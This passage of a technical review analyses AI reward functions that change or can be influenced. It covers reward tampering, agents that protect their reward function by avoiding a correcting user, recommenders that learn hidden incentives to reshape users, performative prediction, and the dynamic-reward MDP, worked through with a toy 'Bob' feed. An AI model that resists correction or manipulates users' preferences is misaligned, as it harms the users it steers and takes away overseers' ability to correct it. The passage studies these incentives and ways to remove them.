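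One remedy is to have the agent score all future steps with its present reward function, so that it maximises the sum of R(s_t; θ_k) with k fixed at the present step. The agent then gains nothing directly from a more generous reward function, since it won't use the new one to score its present plans. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimisation and trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite themselves.

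But the reward function may still change, and the agent will then plan with the new one. It may push rocks into the goal area for several steps and later push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency because the objective is different at each step, so the plan that was best earlier is no longer best. Strotz's consumer has the same trouble, although in that case the cause is the passage of time and here it is an event that changes θ. The agent can respond in two ways:

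- A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) foresees that its later actions will follow the later reward function. It therefore has a reason to protect its present reward function, so that its later actions go on serving it.
- A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would choose all later actions by its present reward function. It has no reason to protect that function or to change it, because in its plans a change makes no difference to what it will do.

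The TI-considering and TI-ignoring robots are Strotz's sophisticated and naive planners. Suppose a robot currently gets 1 for delivering a rock and −1 for a diamond, and passing the user reverses these rewards. It can deliver four items if it walks past her and three if it takes a detour (own arithmetic). The TI-considering robot expects that it would deliver four diamonds after passing the user, which are worth −4 under its current reward, so it takes the detour and gets 3. The TI-ignoring robot wrongly expects to keep delivering rocks, so it compares 4 with 3 and walks past. The user corrects it, and it delivers four diamonds.

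In the deposit example, naivety cost the planner money. Here it also leaves the robot worse off by its original reward function, with −4 instead of 3, but the user wanted this result. A person who binds their later self may be acting wisely, but a machine that does so may be refusing correction.

In the grid, the outcomes are as follows.

| Agent | Reward function that scores the future | What the best agent does |
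|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Whichever is running at each step | Sets both rewards to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | The present one | Avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks |
| TI-ignoring | The present one | Neither avoids the user nor changes the tiles, and gathers diamonds |
| Direct learning | The intended one, which it infers from what the user does | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
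| Counterfactual | The one the user would have set if the agent had followed a safe, fixed policy | Works out that the user would have wanted diamonds, and gathers them |

The last two agents try to learn the user's aims from a source that their own actions cannot influence. Unlike a TI-ignoring agent, they can plan for likely corrections. But they may ignore a genuine correction if they judge it uninformative, and an agent that seeks information about the user's wishes might forcefully interrogate the user.

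Everitt and colleagues give three conditions under which a TI-considering agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it: the reward function doesn't directly affect the rest of the world, it carries no information about how the world works, and each reward depends only on the state of the world at that step. Under the first and third conditions, a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function. These conditions suit a computer program better than a person. Bob's tastes affect what he tells his friends, so an agent might have a reason to change them even if it never used them to score its plans (own inference). Everitt and colleagues prefer neither agent in general, since a TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidents and a TI-ignoring agent lets the user change it.

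Because the intended reward function never changes, the user judges the outcome by a fixed standard. Without that standard, tampering would be indistinguishable from an ordinary change in the state of the world. If a user's own wishes change, a direct learning agent has to treat the new wishes as further evidence about a single underlying aim, and may conclude that one set of wishes was a mistake (own inference). This is reasonable for a user who asked for rocks by mistake, but much less so for the two Bobs.

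### Incentives in a diagram

Everitt and colleagues reach these conclusions by drawing causal influence diagrams, in which square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamond nodes are what it maximises, and round nodes are everything else. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to something it maximises. The ordinary agent has such a path from its first action through the next reward function to the next reward, but the TI-ignoring agent does not.

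A missing path proves that the incentive is absent, whatever the numbers in the model and however capable the agent is, but an existing path proves only that there might be an incentive, since the influence along it could be zero or could do the agent no good. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects this test to a formal account of intention, in which an agent brings about an outcome intentionally only if the outcome helps it to gain utility. There must therefore be a path from its decision through the outcome to its utility. Under this account, a system that changes Bob's beliefs as a by-product of showing him news he likes would do so unintentionally.

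### Incentives that a training method hides

An incentive in the diagram may have no effect on what a real system learns. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies recommenders that predict which articles users will click. Such a system can become more accurate by predicting better, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change that a system causes in its own inputs. An incentive to cause such a change is present if the change would improve performance, revealed if a capable learner would discover this, and pursued if the learner acts on it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

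A common way to hide such incentives is to make the learner myopic, so that it values only the immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this works reliably, using a game in which an agent plays against its own previous action. The agent's reward at each step is as follows.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

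Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1. A myopic agent should therefore always defect, even though this gives −0.5 per step and always cooperating would give 0. The plain myopic learners passed this test.

The result changed with population-based training, in which many copies of a learner train side by side and copies of the best performers regularly replace the worst. Each learner was still myopic, but those that happened to cooperate collected more reward and so were copied more often. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. The same thing happened in a second test, in which a forecaster could give up some accuracy on one target to make another easier to predict later. In both tests, the reward stayed the same and only the training method changed.

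Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, also failed without any selection among copies. It cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs with the discount factor at 0. While cooperating, it mostly received the reward of 0 that follows earlier cooperation, and while defecting, it mostly received −0.5. Its estimates mixed up the effects of the present and previous actions, so cooperating could look as good as defecting. The planner that treated Bob's change as a trend made the reverse mistake, because it did not account for an effect of its own actions.

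Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which rotates the learners among several copies of the environment so that each investment benefits the next learner to arrive. Swapping nearly eliminated the problem in both tests, except in some small populations with very frequent selection, where the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

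The recommender is scored on its accuracy for whichever users it has at the time, so users it has influenced count the same as any others. Its designers consider it cheating to raise accuracy by influencing users, but they leave this objection out of the reward because it is hard to write down. Krueger and colleagues distinguish hiding an incentive to change people's preferences from giving the system an incentive to preserve them. They usually favour hiding the incentive, because good arguments and evidence should still be able to change people's minds.

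### Cutting the path through the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, aim to remove the incentive itself. They divide the state into an ordinary part and a delicate part, such as political beliefs, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that don't run through the delicate part. To calculate it, the agent scores each plan as if the delicate part developed the way it would under some default action, whatever the plan does to it.

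In their example, a robot tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way would give 10, but a person is standing on the path. The robot can push the person into the river without a penalty and then take the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. Under the path-specific objective, the robot has to calculate as if the person will still be on the path, so it expects no reward from the short way and takes the long way for a reward of 1.

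The method is meant for cases in which nobody can write down the right penalty, as with people's beliefs. In this example a designer could penalise the pushing, and a reward of −11 for it would give the ordinary agent's plan a score of −1. The method also lets the robot respond to changes that have already happened. If the robot acts at random one time in ten, it sometimes pushes the person by accident and then takes the short way, which raises its average reward to 1.43.

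This example applies the method to Bob, with his condition as the delicate part (own arithmetic). The system assumes that his condition will develop as it would if the system left him alone. While he is natural, showing him a video scores −100 and brings no later reward, so the system leaves him alone. If a friend has already influenced him, a video scores 100 now, so the system shows one. The video keeps him influenced, so the system shows another at the next step. The system therefore never turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it also never lets him recover if he has become one. The equilibrium between his two selves required the same behavior. Removing the incentive to change Bob doesn't stop the system from changing him or keeping him as he is.

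Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part of the state is stable, meaning that actions which don't aim to change it are unlikely to do harm. Stability is hard to prove, and it may fail if the content that best suits a user's present outlook is also radicalising. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But each time users in that simulation see something, they like it a little more, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

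In practice, the designer also has to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a trusted policy, a forecast of how the delicate part tends to develop, or simply its present value, and they show that several earlier proposals amount to one of these choices. Current-RF optimisation, for example, treats the reward function as the delicate part and uses its present value as the default. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effect that the agent is supposed to maximise, because they can't show what would have happened if an action had affected the world by one route and not by another, so the designer needs further assumptions or a simulator. The objective evaluates the remaining steps using the reward as it would have been under the default, so a designer who picks a default also picks an evaluator (own inference).

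### Predictions that change what they predict

Statisticians approached the matter from forecasting, where a prediction can change the outcome. In an example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative. Let φ stand for the settings of a predictive model, and D(φ) for the data that the world produces once people act on the model's predictions. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data it brings about:

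$$\mathrm{PR}(\varphi)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\varphi)}\big[\ell(Z;\varphi)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the error on one case Z. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest error on the data it brings about, so retraining on that data would return the same model. A model can have either property without the other.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Each case has a feature X equal to 1 or −1, and the model predicts that the outcome occurs with probability 1/2 + φX. The actual probability is 1/2 + μX + εφX, where ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. They prove that the stable model has φ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has φ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The values in the table were calculated for this report with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2.

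| Model | φ | Prediction when X = 1 | How often the outcome then occurs | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before deployment | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right. The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated but have lower error, because the exaggeration makes the outcome more predictable. The same incentive that Krueger and colleagues found in recommenders appears here in a model with one parameter and no reinforcement learning.

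Companies often retrain their models when the data shift. Retraining in the coin example moves φ from 0.2 to 0.24, then to 0.248, and so on towards the stable value of 0.25 (own arithmetic). Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the error function is smooth and curved enough and small changes in the model have only small effects on the data. If any one of these conditions is not met, retraining may not converge. Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then jumps between 0 and 1 for ever, and no stable model exists.

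Bob falls outside the theorem for a similar reason, since a single video reverses his scores. Repeated replanning in his case also settled on different policies depending on where it started. Even when a stable model exists, it may be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) contains an example in which methods that search for stable models end up at the model with the highest performative risk. Self-fulfilling predictions easily meet the condition for stability in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), which is that the data a model induces cannot show the model to be suboptimal.

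All of this work evaluates predictions with an error function ℓ, which the institution making the predictions chooses and never changes. The people the predictions are about appear only as data. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that performative prediction assumes that people's responses are smooth, whereas related models describe what those people want. The framework can therefore show that a bank's predictions have raised the default rate, but it cannot represent this as a loss to the borrowers. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) treats accuracy and steering people towards an outcome as separate goals. It gives the example of a medical forecast meant to prevent the illness it predicts. If the forecast succeeds, its prediction turns out to be wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field as the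 search for algorithms that do well on the data their own models bring about, which leaves the goal to whoever chooses ℓ.

### Policies that change the world they meet

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the idea to agents that act step by step. When an agent adopts a policy π, the reward function becomes r_π and the transition probabilities become P_π. The paper's examples are recommender systems, which change who uses them and how, and self-driving cars, which change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. A performatively optimal policy earns the most when each policy is evaluated in the environment it brings about. A performatively stable policy earns at least as much as any other policy would in the environment that the stable policy brings about, though another policy might earn more in the environment it would itself bring about.

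Their example has one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy takes a with probability p, then a is worth 1/2 − εp and b is worth 1/2 + εp. Always taking b is stable, because with p = 0 both actions are worth 1/2 and the agent has no reason to switch. But taking a with probability 1/4 makes b more valuable and earns 1/2 + ε/8 per step on average, which is 0.525 instead of 0.5 when ε = 0.2 (own arithmetic). An agent that keeps taking b never discovers this, because it only sees the environment in which both actions are worth 1/2.

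Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to an approximately stable policy if the environment responds smoothly enough and the objective includes a penalty that keeps the policy from concentrating on too few actions. A more sensitive environment requires a larger penalty. The proof is harder than the one for predictions because a change in the transition probabilities also changes which patterns of state visits are possible.

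Bob's case shows what the two standards would mean for a person (own arithmetic). Suppose the system uses one policy long enough for Bob to adapt before its designers retrain it. If it always leaves him alone, he is natural, and leaving him alone is the best reply to natural Bob. If it always shows him videos, he is influenced, and showing them is the best reply to influenced Bob. Both policies are therefore stable, but only showing videos is performatively optimal, because it earns 100 per step and leaving him alone earns 10. A designer who required only stability would keep Bob in whichever state the first version of the system produced, while one who required optimality would always choose the policy that makes him a conspiracy theorist.

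In this framework each policy has one reward function, so a policy is judged only by the preferences of the person it has produced. A run also doesn't show how the person changed, because the environment switches as soon as the agent adopts a policy. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, relax this assumption by letting the new environment depend on the old one as well as on the policy. They propose a retraining method that combines data from several deployments, which helps most when the environment changes slowly. People's tastes probably do change slowly, so a designer who retrains too early would judge the policy by the tastes of someone who has only partly changed (own inference).

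The 2025 successor, *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, criticises all earlier work in the field for settling for stable policies, and aims at the optimal one. For an agent whose competitors adapt to it, one of the paper's motivating cases, this is a clear improvement, because the agent is supposed to maximise its own reward. For Bob's feed, the same change would replace a system that might not influence his preferences with one that always does.

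## The dynamic-reward decision process of 2024

Performative reinforcement learning evaluates each policy by the preferences of the person that policy produces. Once the feed has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, this evaluation leaves out natural Bob's low scores. The dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues includes a score from every version of the person for every step, and leaves open which of those scores should count.

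### The definition

A DR-MDP has five parts, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the world outside the person.
- Θ is the set of values that the reward parameter θ can take.
- A is the set of actions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′, if the system takes action a while the world is in s and the person is in θ.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward function of the evaluator θ, and there is one for each θ in Θ.

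The transition function determines how both s and θ change, so an action can change the person as well as the world. In Bob's case, S has one state because nothing outside him changes. Θ contains "natural" and "influenced", and Bob starts as "natural". The actions in A are leaving him alone and showing him the content.

R_θ takes only a step's state, action and next state as input. The subscript θ denotes the evaluator, who need not be the person present at that step.

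A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_\theta(s_0,a_0,s_1)+R_\theta(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\dots+R_\theta(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)\big]$$

Here θ has no time subscript because the same θ is used to evaluate the whole run. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every θ in Θ. Bob's case is normatively ambiguous at any horizon because natural Bob never wants the content shown and influenced Bob always does.

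Evaluators can disagree strongly about scores without creating any ambiguity about which policy is best. Suppose natural Bob scored leaving him alone at 10 and a video at 0, while influenced Bob scored them at 100 and 90. The two Bobs would be 90 points apart on every step, but never showing a video would be the best policy for both (own arithmetic).

Carroll and colleagues include only reachable evaluators, those that at least one policy has some chance of bringing about. If the system had no conspiracy videos, and Bob never changed for other reasons, influenced Bob would be unreachable and his scores would not matter. A system with more ways to influence Bob therefore has to account for more evaluators (own inference). The restriction also leaves out the people we would like to be but can't become. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that including such people would require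 harder value judgements. Adding an evaluator can create normative ambiguity but can never remove it, since a policy then has to be best according to one more evaluator (own derivation).

### The objective

To choose a policy in an ambiguous case, the designer needs an objective U that scores each trajectory ξ. The best policy is the one whose trajectories have the highest expected score.

The value of the first section's four-step run, in which the system shows Bob the content twice and then leaves him alone twice, depends heavily on U. Natural Bob's total for the run is −180 and influenced Bob's is 0. If U adds up the scores Bob gives each step at the time, the total is −100 + 100 − 100 + 10 = −90 (own arithmetic). U could also use the scores of the first evaluator, the last one, or one who never appeared in the run.

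Because U scores one run at a time, it cannot express every goal a designer might have. Suppose Bob has a 30% chance of becoming a conspiracy theorist without the system, and the designer wants the system to keep that chance at 30%. If U scores runs in which he becomes one differently from runs in which he doesn't, its average is highest when the chance is either 0% or 100%. If the two scores are equal, every chance gives the same average (own derivation). The designer's goal is a condition on all the runs taken together. Two of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare include such conditions, so they do not fit the paper's definition of U (own inference). They are closer to constrained MDPs, which limit averages over runs.

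### Where the older models fit

We can draw any run as a grid with a row for each evaluator and a column for each step. The DR-MDP fills in the whole grid, and each older model uses part of it. Carroll and colleagues point out that an ordinary MDP is a DR-MDP with one evaluator. I derived the other entries in this table.

| Older model | How θ changes | Scores that the model uses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | It doesn't change | The only row |
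| Non-stationary MDP | Regardless of the actions | One score per column, from the evaluator present at that step |
| Time-inconsistent preferences | Like a clock, by one each day | For each day's choice, the row of that day's self |
| Multi-objective MDP | The model ignores it | The total of every row, as a vector |

To get a non-stationary MDP, suppose that the transition function splits into two parts:

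$$T(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)=P(s'\mid s,\theta,a)\,Q(\theta'\mid\theta)$$

The action does not appear in Q, so the system cannot affect θ. For a given sequence of evaluators, let r_t be the reward function of the evaluator present at step t, and let p_t be P with θ set to θ_t. If each step is scored by the evaluator present at that step, the total is the sum of the r_t, which is what a non-stationary MDP with rewards r_t and transitions p_t maximises. For example, if a friend influences Bob after five days, r_t is natural Bob's reward function for the first five days and influenced Bob's after that.

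Q must also not depend on the state s. If Bob became more open to conspiracy theories when he slept badly, a system could change him by keeping him up late. Carroll and colleagues' general test covers such cases. They call a reward uninfluenceable if every policy produces the same probabilities for the sequence of evaluators.

An exogenous θ does not by itself make the problem non-stationary. If natural Bob judges all ten days, the reward function is the same every day and the problem is an ordinary MDP, even though the friend changes Bob halfway through. Becker's fixed function for enjoyment also uses the score of the person present in each column, but in his theory the person's actions change θ.

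#### θ as a clock

Time inconsistency needs one evaluator per date. Let θ be a date τ, which moves forward by one at each step whatever the system does. The discount on a step depends on the distance between its date t and τ. Since R_θ takes only the step as input, s must contain t as well. If x is everything else in the state, the evaluator on date τ has the reward function

$$R_\tau\big((x,t),a,(x',t+1)\big)=\lambda(t-\tau)\,r(x,a,x')$$

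From date τ onward, λ is Strotz's discount function. For earlier steps, the modeller must choose a convention. Strotz's planner could disregard the past because no choice could change it. In a DR-MDP, however, optimality with respect to θ covers the whole run, including the steps before that evaluator appeared.

Suppose a person discounts exponentially with γ = 0.5 and can take 10 on day 0 or 12 on day 1. On day 0 the options are worth 10 and 6 (own arithmetic), so they take the 10. Such a person never goes back on a plan, but whether their day-1 self approves of the choice depends on the convention for valuing past rewards.

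| Weight on yesterday's reward | Value on day 1 of having taken 10 | Value on day 1 of taking 12 | Day-1 self prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | to have waited |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | to have waited |
| 2 (the discount curve extended backwards) | 20 | 12 | to have taken the 10 |

Under the first two conventions, the DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous even though the person's plans are consistent. Under the third, each self's scores are a fixed multiple of the day-0 self's, so all the selves rank policies the same way. The third convention is an odd description of memory, since it makes yesterday's pleasures count double, but only this convention makes normative ambiguity agree with Strotz's "harmony case".

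Beta-delta discounting produces ambiguity under any of these conventions. In the earlier choice between 10 on day 1 and 15 on day 2, the day-0 self prefers to wait and the day-1 self prefers to take the 10. Neither reward is in the past for either self, so the weight on past rewards makes no difference.

The DR-MDP represents this disagreement but not the game that sophisticated selves play. In that game, each self chooses its best reply to what the others will do, while a policy that is optimal for U maximises a single number. In the chore example, the only equilibrium rule that ignored the date was to do the chore with a probability of about 8% each day. No U can make randomising necessary, because a randomised policy's score is an average over the deterministic policies it mixes, so at least one of them does at least as well (own derivation).

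#### Leaving out who is present

A multi-objective MDP puts every evaluator's score in a vector, regardless of which evaluator occurs. If θ does not affect how the world changes, the planner can drop it from the state. Bob's θ has no such effect, so the totals for each Bob depended only on the number of showings. If influenced Bob also sent the videos to his friends, the planner would have to keep his condition in the state to predict what his friends would see, although his condition would still not enter the reward vector (own inference).

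If θ is left out, the designer cannot use the objective to tell whether the content reached Bob when he wanted it, which was the difference between the alternating run and the run in two blocks.

### Can θ simply go in the state?

The strongest objection to the DR-MDP is that it is unnecessary. Modellers routinely add missing facts to the state, and they could do the same with θ. The state would then be the pair (s, θ), and a single reward function would depend on both. Computer scientists call an MDP whose state has separate components a factored MDP. Bob's condition would be an ordinary state variable, like the battery charge of the can-collecting robot.

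Carroll and colleagues themselves prove a theorem that supports the objection. For any objective U in a DR-MDP, there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. They build it as follows:

1. The state at step t is the whole history so far: every state, evaluator and action up to that point.
2. Each transition adds the latest action, state and evaluator to the history.
3. The reward is 0 at every step except the last, when it is U(ξ).

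$$\dot R(\dot s_t,a_t)=\begin{cases}U(\xi) & \text{if } t=H-1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The dots mark the parts of the new MDP. Each run's total reward in the new MDP equals its score under U, so every policy has the same average in both, and the same policies are best.

Two details of the proof need care (own observations). First, the policies in the DR-MDP must be able to depend on the whole history, since those in the new MDP can. Second, the history in the printed proof ends with the last action, so it leaves out the person's condition after that action. If U depends on that condition, the MDP has to assign the reward once it is known.

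The construction can require a lot of computation. Over ten steps, Bob's system could face 1,023 different histories when choosing an action, although Bob has only two conditions (own calculation).

#### When (s, θ) is enough

Some objectives need much less than the full history. If the evaluator present at each step scores that step, the reward in the new MDP is

$$\dot R\big((s,\theta),a,(s',\theta')\big)=R_\theta(s,a,s')$$

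The transition function T already gives the probabilities of the next pair (s′, θ′) from the present pair and the action. The pair therefore satisfies the Markov condition, and the usual backward calculation applies. With h steps left, the best attainable total is

$$V_h(s,\theta)=\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(s,a,s')+V_{h-1}(s',\theta')\big],\qquad V_0=0$$

The table gives the value of each action for Bob when the system chooses the best actions afterwards (own arithmetic).

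| Steps left | Natural Bob: leave alone | Natural Bob: show | Influenced Bob: leave alone | Influenced Bob: show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −90 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −80 | 300 |

With three steps left, showing natural Bob the content yields −100 now plus 200 from influenced Bob over the next two steps. We get 100, the same best total as before, without listing the eight possible runs.

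#### When it is not enough

Suppose instead that Bob scores the whole run by the preferences he has after the last step. The table compares two ways of starting a three-step run, using figures calculated for this report.

| First two steps | Total if the third step is to show | Total if the third step is to leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Show, show | 300 | −190 |
| Leave alone, show | 100 | −80 |

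Both openings leave Bob influenced with one step to go. If the reward depends only on his present condition, the action and the date, the third step adds the same amount after either opening, so the same opening must be better whichever third step follows. But the first opening is better if the run ends with a showing, because influenced Bob judges the run, and the second is better if it ends with leaving him alone, because natural Bob judges it. No reward of this kind can therefore reproduce even the ranking of the four runs (own derivation).

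Adding the number of showings so far to the state solves the problem, since this number and Bob's final condition determine the total. In general, when the last evaluator scores everything, the state must include a running total for each evaluator as well as (s, θ). For an arbitrary U, it may have to include the full history. Carroll and colleagues leave open how much the state must include for each objective.

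The procrastinator described by Pitis needs a similar repair, because the best plan depends on whether the person has already played.

Computer scientists have studied such limits for rewards in general. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) finds that each of three types of task includes cases that no Markov reward function can express. A Markov reward function depends only on the latest step. The paper also gives efficient procedures that find a suitable reward function or report that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks.

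*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. One formalism counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. One of the 17 is an arbitrary function from trajectories to numbers, averaged over runs, and U has this form (own inference). Such functions capture many intuitive goals but are generally intractable to optimise. The paper found no formalism that was both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise.

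These results are compatible with the reduction theorem, because they assume a fixed set of environment states and the theorem adds new ones. But they make the theorem less useful in practice, since a planner may not be able to handle the enlarged problem. Carroll and colleagues mention the limits of Markov rewards as a possible reason to doubt that theories of alignment should rest on reward functions at all.

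### What the reduction leaves undecided

Carroll and colleagues answer the objection by asking what a single reward function of (s, θ) should contain. It could contain the score given by the person present at each step, but that adopts one particular objective without justifying it. Each step also takes the person from θ_t to θ_{t+1}, and this choice ignores the scores under θ_{t+1} and under every other θ not present at that step.

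Carroll and colleagues note that the choice can have strange results even when there is no normative ambiguity. Suppose both Bobs agree that the system should never show a video. Natural Bob scores being left alone at 10 and a video at 0, and influenced Bob scores them at 100 and 90. If the Bob present at each step scores that step, the best three-step plan is to show a video twice and then leave him alone, for a total of 0 + 90 + 100 = 190. Never showing a video totals only 30. Yet natural Bob prefers never showing a video by 30 to 10, and influenced Bob does by 300 to 280 (own arithmetic). The objective favours influencing Bob against the wishes of both evaluators because influenced Bob gives higher scores to everything.

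Carroll and colleagues conclude that the objective requires scores that are truthful and comparable between selves, which is hard to ensure. Natural Bob scores the first video at −100, but one could argue that he would score it much lower if he really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist. Over ten steps, his score would have to be below −800 to make leaving him alone the best plan. If he puts it at −801, influenced Bob can make showing the video the best plan again by raising his own score from 100 to 101, since −801 + 9 × 101 = 108, which is more than the 100 from leaving him alone. Natural Bob would then have to go below −809, and so on (own arithmetic). Carroll and colleagues call this strategic voting and point out that the process never settles.

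On the other reading, the factored MDP leaves open whose scores to use, just as a DR-MDP without a U does. Carroll and colleagues argue that the DR-MDP is still the better tool because it has a notation for the scores of people who are absent. For example, it can represent an unmanipulated person's objection to a future in which they are happily manipulated.

The theorem and the reply are compatible because the theorem takes U as given. If two designers disagree about whether natural or influenced Bob should judge the feed, each can use the theorem to get an MDP with the optimal policy for their own objective, but they can't use it to settle the disagreement.

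Putting θ in the state is enough when nobody disputes the objective. *When not to help* (2025) models an AI system that decides at each step whether to give a person advice. The state includes the person's engagement, θ, which the system cannot observe directly. The system maximises a single cumulative reward. Engagement affects how the person decides and whether they follow the advice, but it does not provide a competing standard for judging the outcome (own inference).

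The DR-MDP's advantage over a factored MDP is also smaller than the reply suggests (own derivation). Taken together, the reward functions R_θ(s, a, s′) contain the same numbers as a single function R((s, θ), a, s′). For Bob, both have four scores. The DR-MDP adds the assumption that natural Bob's −100 also applies to a video shown to influenced Bob.

That assumption may be false. Natural Bob might find it mildly annoying to watch a video himself (−5) but dread being someone who enjoys such videos (−100). R_natural can hold only one of these scores. The modeller can fix this by also recording Bob's condition in s, as the clock example did with the date. This gives eight scores instead of four, one for each combination of evaluator, person present and action. Carroll and colleagues note a related limitation, that people in their model cannot explicitly score a change from one evaluator to another,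 and suggest allowing this in future versions.

More scores would still not determine U. Carroll and colleagues argue this by imagining a system that starts at random with either Bob or Diana, the woman with the AI trainer, whose scores are the same as Bob's. An objective that uses only the scores and transitions has to treat the two cases alike, so it gets one of them wrong if the scores that should count are those of Bob in his natural state and Diana in her energised state.

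An objective could distinguish the cases if the state recorded whether the system was offering conspiracy theories or exercise. But the designer would have to decide beforehand what should happen in each case (own inference). Carroll and colleagues accept that this is easy for toy examples, but think it is often prohibitively hard for a system like a social media feed, which may influence a user's hobbies, travel plans and politics.

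### What θ measures

In a video game, the score is part of the rules, but a person's reward function has to be measured. Carroll and colleagues define it informally as whatever a state-of-the-art reward-learning technique would produce if applied to the person now to find how they would evaluate any possible step. If the technique gives different results at different times, the reward function has changed. Carroll and colleagues think this would happen in almost any domain given enough time, for example if the two measurements were 80 years apart.

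This definition makes θ depend on the method of measurement. Many reward-learning techniques assume that people know all the relevant facts and choose better options more often than worse ones. Such a technique might produce a reward function in which a weak chess player wants to lose, or people who click on clickbait want more of it. Moods, hunger and false beliefs can all end up in the learned reward function, which is why Carroll and colleagues speak of a cognitive state instead of a preference.

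"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" leaves open whether all such changes should count as changes in reward. If an assistant serves you breakfast and you don't want another one straight afterwards, it seems odd to say that your reward function has changed. The paper takes the same view of someone who has only learned a new fact. With better measurement, hunger and knowledge would move out of the reward parameters θ and into the state s.

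Separating beliefs from preferences could remove the normative ambiguity in Bob's case. Suppose the videos claim that the water supply is poisoned, and both Bobs value true warnings at 100 and false alarms at −100. They then have the same reward function and disagree only about whether the water is poisoned. If it isn't, that reward function, applied to the facts, favours never showing the videos (own inference). Carroll and colleagues mention that every step could be scored as the person would score it with correct beliefs, and add that this is itself a value judgement. They also say that a designer who models beliefs separately will probably want a U that the system can't increase by deceiving the person.

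Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has one true reward function, and argue that we couldn't find it if it existed. We could try to correct the person's feedback for every bias, but earlier work has shown that it is impossible in general to learn those biases from behaviour. We could also try to put the person in a state where they gave unbiased feedback, but philosophers set demanding conditions for such an ideal observer, including omniscience in one version. Carroll and colleagues expect measured reward functions to keep changing, or at least to keep appearing to change.

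Another problem is that nobody can ask Bob how he would rate the feed as a conspiracy theorist before he has become one. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning from many people, on the assumption that people in the same cognitive state share a reward function and change in the same way. For Bob, this means asking existing conspiracy theorists. If people who found the theories themselves differ from those whom a feed persuaded, the first group's answers would be a poor guide to the scores Bob would give after the feed influenced him (own inference).

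### A criticism from 2026

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that θ belongs in the state, but argues that the DR-MDP models preferences too simply. People have several layers of preference at once, from short-term wants and practical goals to identity and values, and these can conflict.

The DR-MDP could represent layered preferences, since θ can be any kind of object. The difficulty is that R_θ returns a single number (own inference). Tired Diana may want to rest and also want to be someone who exercises. Her score of −100 for a nudge hides this conflict, and the conflict might be a good reason to treat her case differently from Bob's.

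The paper's own model separates out two more components. The person's beliefs, b, become part of the state alongside the world x and the preferences θ. The interaction structure, m, covers how the system presents information and frames options:

$$(x_{t+1},\theta_{t+1},b_{t+1})\sim P(\cdot\mid x_t,\theta_t,b_t,a_t,m_t)$$

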